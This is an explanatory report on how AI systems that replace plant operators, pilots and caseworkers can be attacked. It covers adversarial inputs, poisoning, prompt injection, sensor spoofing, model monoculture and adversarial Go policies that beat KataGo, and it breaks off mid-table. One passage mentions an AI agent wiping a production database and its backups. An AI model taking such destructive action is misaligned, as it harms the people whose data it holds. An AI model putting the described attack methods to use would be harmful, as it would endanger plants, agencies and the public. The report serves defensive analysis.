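# Attacks on AI systems that replace human experts in industry, aviation and public administration

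## What it means for an AI system to take an expert's place, and how it can be attacked

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make some of the decisions that plant operators, pilots and caseworkers used to make. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a chemical process, misdirect an aircraft or divert benefit payments once had to deceive a trained person or break into their equipment. When an AI system has the job, the attacker can try to deceive it instead. The danger is greatest in critical operations, meaning work whose failure can injure people, stop an essential service or wrongly move large public sums.

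Replacing an operator with an AI model may or may not help an attacker. An experienced operator may spot a false reading that a model would accept, but operators also get tired, open fraudulent emails and trust instruments they shouldn't. The effect depends largely on how much of the job the operator still does.

### Four degrees of substitution

Substitution means giving an AI system a decision that a trained person used to make, either entirely or with that person only approving or watching. It comes in degrees, as in the case of an AI system that helps control a valve feeding steam to a distillation column. If the system *advises*, it shows the operator a suggested valve position, and the operator decides and sets the valve. If it *acts after approval*, it prepares the command and waits for the operator to accept it. If it *acts unless vetoed*, it announces the command and carries it out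 after a set time if nobody objects. If it *acts alone*, it moves the valve, and the operator finds out by watching the plant.

For the attacker, the difference is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the AI only advises or needs approval, the valve stays where it was. That can be dangerous in a running plant, but the attacker doesn't get to choose the movement. Under a veto rule, the command goes through unless the operator objects, so the attacker only needs the operator to be busy with something else. When the AI acts alone, the remaining protection against a deceived model is the interlocks, which are fixed safeguards, separate from the decision-maker, that block an unsafe action whoever orders it.

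An AI system that only gives advice does not formally replace the operator, who still makes the decisions, but in practice it can come to do so. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. An operator who has taken several hundred good suggestions may accept the next one without reading it. Advice can also influence what the operator looks at. Emerson (2026), an American maker of control systems, introduced five AI agents for power and water plants in July 2026 and promised that operators "always retain command". One of the five ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive at once. An attacker who could corrupt that ranking might hide a critical alarm from the operator without tampering with any plant equipment.

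The industry itself draws fewer distinctions. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a slide presentation for the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a shift from "AI advises" to "AI decides & acts, human oversees". Overseeing could mean being able to veto each action or just being able to switch the system off, which helps only after somebody has noticed that something is wrong.

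### Where AI sits in an industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to arrange a plant's devices and networks in levels, from the instruments on the pipes up to the business offices. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each level. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued this joint guidance in December 2025.

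| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to reveal deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Distributed control systems and operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
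| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and stores of past plant data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Business computing and analysis | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data for threats |

The agencies expect predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5. Products on sale partly match this. Emerson (2026) announced in December 2026 that language-model agents would work inside its refinery simulation and planning software, helping planners decide, for example, which crude oil to buy. These agents don't operate valves, but a bad plan can still affect the process when people carry it out. ABB, a Swiss-Swedish competitor, builds in this separation by letting customers run AI decision support in a digital environment that is connected to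 the control layer but separate from it, according to Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS*.

In the agencies' example for Level 2, though, a model warns an operator, who then acts. At least one company has let AI do much more than that.

### A learned controller at a chemical plant

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level. To save money, the plant heats the column with waste heat from elsewhere and uses steam only for the shortfall. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

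Ordinary automation couldn't cope. The standard industrial method, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, takes the error *e* between a target and a measurement and computes a correction *u* from its present size, its accumulated past and its rate of change:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*

PID control works badly when several disturbances occur at once. Engineers had also tried advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to set targets for the PID loops, but that hadn't worked either. So operators adjusted two valves by hand, judging as they went how each change would affect the level.

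Yokogawa replaced that judgement with an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state of the plant. It trained on a simulator that the engineers had built from the plant's design information, and Chai puts the number of learning cycles at only 30 to 40. The engineers compared the resulting model with past and live plant data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators then entered the model's values into the control system themselves. The model was given direct control of the valves only after this advisory period.

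The controller ran two valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that people only had to monitor it, and that the plant's existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the companies announced that they had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation. They said it held the level with 40% less steam than manual operation, and Yokogawa (2023) added that it stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year. The system acts alone, though only on the two valves. Staff can stop it, but the company doesn't describe any pause in which they could veto a particular valve movement.

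Chai said in July 2026 that the controller had been in full operation for three years. Yokogawa (2025) says that several FKDPP agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, with much less manual intervention, although a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the company made AI functions a standard part of its CENTUM control system from 19 November 2026.

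All of this comes from the seller and its customers, and their accounts don't quite agree. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified, and Chai lists zero "Model Change and Tuning". But according to the Yokogawa customer account, a new version of the model started work in April 2022, right after the shutdown. Perhaps the old model would still have worked and the engineers just had a better one. The difference matters for security because each new version is another file that somebody could tamper with and that somebody has to check.

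A member of the plant's staff put the controller's reliability at "100%", but this refers to how it handled weather and process disturbances. The trials that the companies describe did not include an adversary, who would search for a reading that makes the model fail.

### Five ways in

An *adversarial input* is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output that the attacker wants. If a model *f* gives the right answer for an input *x*, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) is the answer the attacker wants. For a camera image, "small" may mean too slight for a person to see. For sensor readings from an industrial plant, it may mean that every value stays within its usual range. The attacker does not change the model, but relies on the fact that its output can change sharply in response to differences that a person would ignore.

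*Data poisoning* happens earlier. The attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns so that it later misbehaves, perhaps only in circumstances the attacker has picked. *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025), from the refining-industry magazine PTQ, describes a process for producing FKDPP controllers in which poisoning could matter at several points. The plant supplies two years of process history, an online service uses deep learning to turn the history into a simulator, the algorithm learns on the simulator, and the finished model goes back to the site. Someone who falsified the history could make the simulator misrepresent the plant's physics. The controller would then learn to run the simulated plant well, but the real plant would behave differently. At Yokkaichi, engineers built the simulator from design information, so false operating records would have had less effect.

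*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the model, only to something it will read, such as an email, a supplier's document or a maintenance note. The valve controller at Yokkaichi takes in measurements rather than text, so prompt injection would not work on it. A planning assistant that reads documents from outside the company would be exposed, as would a caseworker's assistant that reads letters from claimants.

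In *sensor spoofing*, the attacker feeds false signals to an instrument to mislead the person or system that relies on it. The attacker may know nothing about the model, because the signal is already false when it reaches the model. A human operator would get the same false reading, so replacing the operator makes spoofing easier only if the operator had another way to tell that the reading was wrong. Spoofing can also deliver an adversarial input, when the attacker chooses the false signal to exploit a particular model's weaknesses.

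*Ordinary network intrusion*, the oldest of the five, can start with a stolen password, an unpatched server or a supplier's remote connection that nobody closed. An intruder who gets far enough can replace the model, change the readings it receives or the commands it sends, or bypass the AI and order the valve to open. The last of these was possible before the plant had any AI. CISA and its partners point out that the traditional risks remain in AI systems. They add that AI makes data theft worse, because training a model often means gathering plant data in one place, and a thief who takes it learns how to target the physical process.

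### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

An attack on an AI decision-maker corrupts what the model perceives, learns or is free to decide. An attack carried out with AI uses a model as a tool, for instance to find a flaw in ordinary software or to write a convincing fraudulent email, and its victim may own no AI. Many reports from 2026 of "AI attacks" concern only this second kind. They can help a plant estimate how many intruders to expect, but a break-in through an ordinary server is not evidence for or against replacing the plant's operators with AI.

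An attack on an AI system can also use AI, since an attacker may use one model to search for inputs that deceive another. Asking what failed helps identify the target. If the attacker's input led the model to a wrong decision, the model was the target. The AI was incidental if the intruder gained control through a compromised password or server, whatever tools they used.

Accidents also get grouped with attacks. Chai's unsourced list of problems, under the heading that AI is scaling faster than people's ability to control it, includes an AI agent that wiped a production database and its backups in nine seconds, a prompt injection that drained $200,000 in cryptocurrency, and the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of $440 million in 45 minutes. Only the prompt injection was an attack on an AI decision-maker. The agent wiped the database without an attacker's involvement, and Knight Capital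 lost its money in 2012 because of a botched release of conventional trading software.

### What the human expert supposedly adds

The case for keeping experts as a defence rests on five claims about what they do. All five are plausible, but any of them could be false for a given job. Yokkaichi provides initial evidence about several of them, though nobody was attacking the plant at the time.

1. **Experts check against an independent source.** An operator who doubts a level reading can compare a second gauge, or go and listen to the pump; CISA and its partners count human senses among the alternative sensors for checking an AI system's output. The claim is only as good as the independence. An operator in a remote control room may have nothing but the screen that displays the model's own inputs.

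2. **Experts notice what makes no sense in context.** During the 35-day trial a member of staff took several calls from operators who wanted to know whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. So they did notice. But as far as anyone has reported, the strange movements were sound ones, and the staff told Yokogawa that the operators had since become comfortable with them. An operator who has learned that odd valve movements are normal may be a worse detector of an attack than one who never met the AI.

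3. **Experts refuse or escalate.** A caseworker can decline to sign a payment order and take it to a supervisor. The Yokkaichi operators escalated too, and it's worth noticing that they rang to ask permission before stopping the controller. In an attack that moved fast, the length of the telephone call would count.

4. **Experts differ from their colleagues.** A trick that works on one operator may fail on the next shift. Copies of one model have no next shift, and the result can be correlated failure: many decision-makers failing on the same input because they share a model, data or design. Yokogawa presents the loss of variety as a selling point, promising of its advisory AI that differences due to operators' proficiency "will disappear". That is good news about the weakest operator. It also means that an attacker has less to be unsure about. Controllers that learn separately for each plant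 would share less than exact copies do, though still the same algorithm and much of the same software.

5. **Experts can run things by hand.** Manual fallback means running an operation by hand when its automated system is down or cannot be trusted. Asked whether AI control had worried them, the Yokkaichi staff answered that they could simply stop the AI and go back to normal operation. But the AI got those two valves because conventional automation couldn't manage them, so going back means going back to people who know how to set them. When the plant formally adopted the controller in 2023, ENEOS Materials' head of production technology named the retirement of experienced personnel as one of the challenges facing the industry.

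## Theory: why a system that beats experts on average can still be easier to attack

Suppose a benefits agency finds that its examiners accept 5% of forged documents and that a model accepts only 2%. On that evidence the agency should use the model, but the evidence comes from forgeries that happened to turn up or were made for a test. An attacker can design a new one to fool this model.

The comparison therefore needs two error rates. Let *f*(*x*) again be the decision on an input *x*, and let *y* be the right answer. The average error is the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* when *x* comes from ordinary work, so each mistake counts in proportion to how often its input occurs. The error on chosen inputs is the probability that at least one permitted change δ makes *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. A change is permitted if the attacker can make it and it doesn't alter the right answer.

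The error rate on inputs chosen by an attacker is at least as high as the average error rate, because the attacker can leave inputs unchanged, and it can be far higher. A mistake that occurs once in ten million ordinary cases hardly affects the average, but an attacker who knows which input causes it can produce it every time. The error rate on chosen inputs depends on what the attacker can alter, what they know about the system and how often they may try. An *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, therefore means little without a description of the test.

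People also do worse on inputs chosen by an attacker than on average inputs, and con artists exploit this. Concluding that a model is easier to attack than a human expert therefore requires some reason to think that this difference is larger for the model.

### Small changes that add up

One reason comes from the simplest kind of model, a weighted sum. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

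*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

It approves a case when *s* exceeds some threshold. An attacker who can change every input by at most *e* raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and *e* = 0.01, each change moves the score by 0.001. Together they move it by 1.0, which is enough to pass a case that was half a point short.

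Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the score would typically move by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03, roughly a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves. An engineer who tested the model with noisy data would correctly conclude that random noise has little effect on its score.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on handwritten digits. A linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. It misclassified 99% after the researchers made every pixel lighter or darker, whichever made an error more likely, by a quarter of the range between blank and ink. People can still read the altered digits.

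The effect depends on the attacker being able to alter many inputs. With ten inputs and the same weights, the largest shift is 0.01. An attacker who can alter only 50 of the 1,000 inputs can cause a shift of at most 0.05. A valve controller that reads a few instruments is therefore less exposed to this attack than a camera system with a million pixels, though a single false reading with a large weight could do the same damage. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that, for a linear model, a successful alteration exists if the input lies closer to the model's dividing line than to the true one, because the attacker can then cross the model's line without crossing the true one.

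Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that deep neural networks were vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption but found that the networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks use. So the weighted sum proves that an accurate model can be fragile, but it can't be used to work out how fragile a given network is. Fragility also depends on training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, while a version trained on such images misclassified 17.9%.

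People would do better on the same images, though not perfectly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that alterations designed to fool machines also shift people's judgements, but far less. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often tell which wrong label a machine would choose, although in one experiment they failed on 3 images out of 48. A person can therefore give a fairly good second opinion on an altered image. This does not apply to a falsified pressure reading, because the operator cannot see the true number.

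### One model in a hundred offices

The second reason to worry about a model is that it can be copied. Suppose 100 offices check documents. In one case, each office has its own examiner, who has an independent 5% chance of passing any given forgery. In the other, all 100 offices use the same model, which passes 2% of forgeries.

An attacker who sends one untested forgery to all 100 offices deceives five examiners on average. If every office uses the model instead, the forgery succeeds at only two offices on average, but it has a 2% chance of succeeding at all 100 and a 98% chance of succeeding at none.

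If the attacker can first test 50 independent variants on the model, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 64%, and that variant will then work everywhere the model is used. Testing 50 variants on a single human examiner is more likely to produce one that works, with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, about 92%, but that variant would still have only a 5% chance with each of the other 99 examiners.

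| | 100 independent examiners | One model in 100 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Offices deceived by one untested forgery, on average | 5 | 2 |
| Offices deceived after testing 50 variants, on average | 5 or 6 | 64 |
| Rejected forgeries on the way to deceiving all 100, on average | 1,900 | 49 |

The last row may matter most in practice, because every rejected forgery gives somebody a chance to raise the alarm. The attacker has to search afresh in each office to get past 100 independent examiners, at about 20 attempts per office, but only has to search once to get past the model. If the model is a commercial product that the attacker can buy or steal, they can search on their own copy, where nobody else sees the 49 failures.

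These figures assume that the variants are independent, the attacker learns the result of each test, every copy of the model treats the same document alike, and nobody updates the model or warns the other offices in the meantime. Real variants of one forgery resemble each other, so 50 of them may be no more likely to succeed than five independent ones, which would lower the 64% to about 10%. An attacker who learns from each rejection would do better than one who guesses independently.

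Limiting how many forgeries an attacker can test helps, but the limit has to be strict. One test gives the attacker a 2% chance of success, two give 4% and three give 5.9%. With three tests, the expected number of deceived offices is already higher than the five that an untested forgery would deceive if human examiners checked it.

The assumption about people could just as easily be wrong. If all the examiners learned from the same manual, one forgery in a hundred might fool all of them. The chance that 50 variants include at least one such forgery would then be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the shared portion were 2%, the examiners would be as exposed as the model, and at 3% they would be more exposed. When an attacker can test forgeries, the model's 2% should therefore be compared with the share of forgeries that fools nearly all the examiners at once, rather than with the 5%.

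*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) provides data on how often human experts make the same mistakes. In the original test, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. False matches were rare, at 0.1%, and no two examiners made the same one. Missed matches were more common, at 7.5%, and a second examiner working blind would repeat about 19% of them. When retested seven months later, examiners repeated only 30% of their own missed matches. A forger who wants a false match would therefore find it hard to fool many of these examiners, though someone who only wants to go unrecognised would find it easier.

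In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it, and ran a million tests on the results in 1984. More than one program failed in 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. Four of the students had made the same mistake about comparing angles, although they had not copied from each other. Some parts of a problem are hard, and people working separately make the same mistakes on them.

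### Would different models help?

An agency could avoid the copying problem by giving different offices different models, if the models made different mistakes. Research on *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, is relevant here, though most of it concerns hiring and lending.

The best-known result on algorithmic monoculture doesn't require an attacker. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns to hire one candidate each. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate ranking that an algorithm supplies to both. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the recruiters, that each firm would rationally choose whatever the other did, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms kept their recruiters. The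 firm that hires second suffers because it must take the runner-up on the same flawed list, whereas its own recruiter would have given a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates.

This shows that one can't judge a system of many decision-makers only by how accurate each one is. It doesn't apply directly to forged claims, though, because benefits offices don't compete for claimants.

Raghavan has since defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the common objections fail, including the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They also suggest that discrimination is easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in many interacting ones. The same might be true of security faults, since an agency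 that discovers a successful forgery can correct one model everywhere overnight, whereas it would have to retrain 100 examiners. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave loss of overall welfare in the hiring market that it models. But that welfare is an average over ordinary candidates, so it does not measure how well a shared algorithm resists an attacker.

Hedden and Raghavan come closest to discussing attacks when they consider gaming, where a candidate raises a score without becoming a better candidate. They accept that a single simple algorithm may be easier to game, and propose averaging many algorithms into one so that a trick aimed at one of them barely changes the result. This works against a candidate who knows only one of the algorithms, but an attacker who can test inputs on the combined system can target it directly. Goodfellow and colleagues reported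 that averaging models didn't significantly reduce their vulnerability.

Separate models may also be less independent than they look. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency may therefore struggle to find models that are both accurate and different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it makes one model less useful for checking another.

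Forecasting gives a similar picture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, though the models may have met some of the outcomes in training. Copies of a single model don't add much either. The usual formula for how many independent judges *N* correlated ones are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

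where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a ρ of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone.

Such numbers can overstate the connection between two models, because models can fail together simply when a question is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and adjusted for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide a real connection. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed hardly correlated, because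 any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies.

A forgery that fools every model is equally useful to an attacker whether the models fail because they share training data or because the case is hard. As Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs, from an operational viewpoint "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The cause does matter to the defender, who has to decide what to buy. If the case is hard, a different model won't help, and a person might not either.

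In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out when training several models would help. They call it a *conjunctive error* when all *k* models fail on the same input. If a model trained on a random data set fails on a given input with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on *k* independent data sets all fail on it with probability *q*ᵏ. For *q* = 2% and two models, that is 0.04%. Retraining on the same data is less reliable, because it can help when a failure came from randomness in training but not when the data lacked the relevant cases. If an agency's records contain no example of a rare kind of document, every model trained on those records may get it wrong, however many times the agency retrains. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove that in the worst case only more independent data reduces such a failure, but an agency or plant usually has only one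 history to draw data from.

### What a second check adds

The other way to get variety is to keep a person behind the model. The probability that a forgery passes both is

P(model passes it) × P(expert passes it, given that the model did)

If the expert judges independently of the model, the second factor is the expert's usual 5%, and 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of forgeries get through. If the expert instead accepts 80% of the forgeries that the model has wrongly passed, 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% get through, sixteen times as many, even though the expert's skill is the same. At 100% acceptance, 2% would get through, the same as with no expert review.

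Accepting 1.6% of forgeries is still better than the 5% an expert accepts working alone, so the agency might be satisfied with that rate for ordinary forgeries. The difference is much larger once the attacker can test documents. With 100 offices, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding a document that the shared model accepts. If an independent expert then checks that document in each office, about five offices pay out, compared with about 80 if the experts accept 80% of the model's mistakes. Experts who trust the model tend to miss the same forgeries it does, which removes most of the variety among the 100 people.

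The 80% is only an illustration, but there is evidence from forensic laboratories that knowing someone else's answer changes an expert's own. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a European study of firearms examiners who checked colleagues' conclusions. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know what the first had decided. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. The study used real cases, where the correct answer was unknown, so it can't show whether the blind checkers were right more often. It does show that a second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion may add very little independent judgment.

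Hiding the model's answer from the expert doesn't always make the expert's errors independent of the model's. A forgery good enough to fool the model may be hard for people to spot too, in which case the expert's error rate on it will be above 5%.

### The case against relying on people

The expert described so far is honest but sometimes makes mistakes. An attacker can also bribe or threaten the expert. The attacker could also phone late on a Friday, claim to be the expert's manager and say that a family will go hungry unless the payment clears today. The expert's 5% error rate doesn't cover these attacks, because it measures how well they read documents, and a bribed examiner may read a document correctly and still approve it.

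Just as an attacker can choose the input that a model handles worst, they can choose the weakest examiner, the end of the longest shift and the most convincing story. If one examiner in a hundred would take a bribe, the probability that a staff of 100 includes at least one who would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Variety among the staff limits how far a single trick will spread, but it also gives the attacker a wider choice of people. It helps the defender against a fraud that needs 10,000 small payments. An attacker who wants one enormous payment, or one valve opened at the wrong moment, may need only one person, and the honesty of the other 99 does not stop them if they can influence who handles the case.

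Approaching people is risky for an attacker because, unlike a model, someone who refuses a bribe can report it. But people also make more errors when they are tired, which models don't. An attacker can exhaust them without approaching them, by sending so many doubtful claims or false alarms that nobody has time to look properly at the one that counts.

Experts can be poor judges even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Scurich and Albright discuss a 2023 proficiency test in which firearms examiners compared bullets that all came from guns other than the reference gun. The examiners declared a false match 19.2% of the time, excluding one easy item. Some had assumed that the test must contain a match. One asked a colleague to verify the false match, and the colleague, who knew the examiner's conclusion, agreed. The bullets varied between test kits, so the figure isn't a precise measure of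 skill. But if examiners can be misled by their own expectations, an attacker who plants an expectation should be able to mislead them at least as well.

Adding an expert can also make a system easier to attack. The 0.1% in the layering example assumes that the expert can only block claims. If claimants can appeal the model's refusals to the expert, and the expert can overturn them, a forgery gets through with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, which is more than the model or the expert would let through alone.

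On this view the second layer should be a fixed check, such as an interlock that stops a valve from opening above a certain pressure, or a rule that holds any payment to a bank account less than a week old. The check doesn't use the model's decision as an input, so that decision can't influence it, and nobody can persuade it to make an exception. Engineers can test it against every case they can think of, and it will behave the same way next year. Even a rule that misses 30% of the harmful actions the model allows would let only 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% through, compared with 1.6% for the deferential expert.

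This is a strong argument, and for physical limits it seems close to decisive. A pressure limit is a short, stable statement of what must never happen, but fraud is harder to describe in advance. A fixed rule stops only what its designer foresaw, and an attacker who learns the limit can stay just inside it, perhaps by making a thousand payments that are each slightly too small to trigger it. All 100 offices also use the same rule, so they share any gap in it. If a pressure rule relies on the same sensor as the model, spoofing that sensor defeats both.

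Removing the examiners still leaves people who can be bribed, because someone has to train the model, approve its updates and set the limits on the interlocks. A corrupt engineer with access to the shared model can compromise 100 offices, whereas a corrupt examiner can compromise only one. There may be only a handful of such engineers, which makes them easier to supervise, but each is also more worth corrupting.

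### What each side would have to show

Much of this dispute is about measurable quantities. People who regard experts as a defence need to know the experts' error rate on inputs that have already fooled the model, rather than their general accuracy, and to measure it while the experts work at normal speed with their normal screen. A small test would be enough. Out of 20 such inputs, independent experts should wrongly accept about one, while experts who accept 80% of the model's mistakes will accept about 16. Testing a second group that doesn't see the model's answer would show how much of the problem is deference. The experts would also have to do better than a fixed check on the same inputs, and still perform well when the attacker is allowed to telephone them.

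Average accuracy isn't enough to justify removing the experts. Anyone who proposes it also needs to know how often attacks on the model succeed when a capable attacker has a stated number of attempts and adapts after each one, and how often an attack input that works on one copy or one vendor's model works on the others. If they propose an interlock instead of a person, they have to test how often the model and the interlock fail together, including when an attacker has corrupted a sensor. They also have to count the remaining engineers and administrators as possible targets.

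This sort of testing can't establish very low failure rates. To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that no more than 0.1% of attacks get through, testers need about 3,000 representative attacks without a single success, and the result holds only for attackers like the ones in the test. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software requires, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Anyone who calculates risk by multiplying a model's tiny error rate by an expert's or an interlock's faces the same difficulty, because the calculation assumes that the two fail independently.

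## Laboratory attacks on models that read sensors and control machines

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Nobody gets hurt when a Go program fails, but the game is a clear test of whether a system that beats every expert can still have a weakness that experts don't share. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than the best professionals. It learned by playing against itself, so throughout training it faced an opponent that was trying to win. A model that runs a valve or reads a camera has usually had much less training against an adversary.

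### A hole in a superhuman player

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers gave it "grey-box" access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. It had to follow the rules of Go during the games.

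The first attacker exploited the scoring by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. After the researchers added a fixed rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which exposed a much more serious weakness.

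This second attack, as *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it, starts with a small group of the attacker's stones, which KataGo surrounds. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones, which by now form a ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A safety design that calls a person whenever the model is unsure would not call anyone while the estimate stayed that high.

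KataGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. More searching reduced its losses slowly. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

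The attacking program plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it. The Go work is unusual among laboratory attacks because people have faced the same moves that defeated KataGo and coped with them easily. A mediocre player watching KataGo's game could have seen that the ring of stones was about to be captured, though this doesn't mean that an amateur would play better than KataGo in an ordinary game.

People could also learn the attack from game records and carry it out themselves, because it relies on a mistaken judgement about a type of shape rather than on one exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server this way, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Engadget's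 *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, citing the Financial Times, reported that he won 14 of 15 games.

Pelrine's version of the attack worked better against other programs than the original did. Without retraining, the researchers' attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand while it searched 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used ring attacks on several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. It took a person who understood the flaw to exploit it fully. Different teams had built these programs separately, yet they failed on the same kind of position, which is the correlated failure described by the theory.

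### Attempts to train it away

To defend against ring attacks, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to set up 0.08% of its practice games with such an attack already under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network used only 32 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The attacker, still using rings, soon won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

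Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed KataGo's defence through two later versions and tested two defences of their own. For the first, they spent nine rounds training a new attacker against the latest defender and then a new defender against that attacker. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network that KataGo used. A convolutional network analyses small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why the program misjudged large rings. The researchers instead trained a Go program of professional strength with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

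All of these defended programs lost to attackers that had trained against them. The December 2023 figures come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained ring attacker | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, network of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
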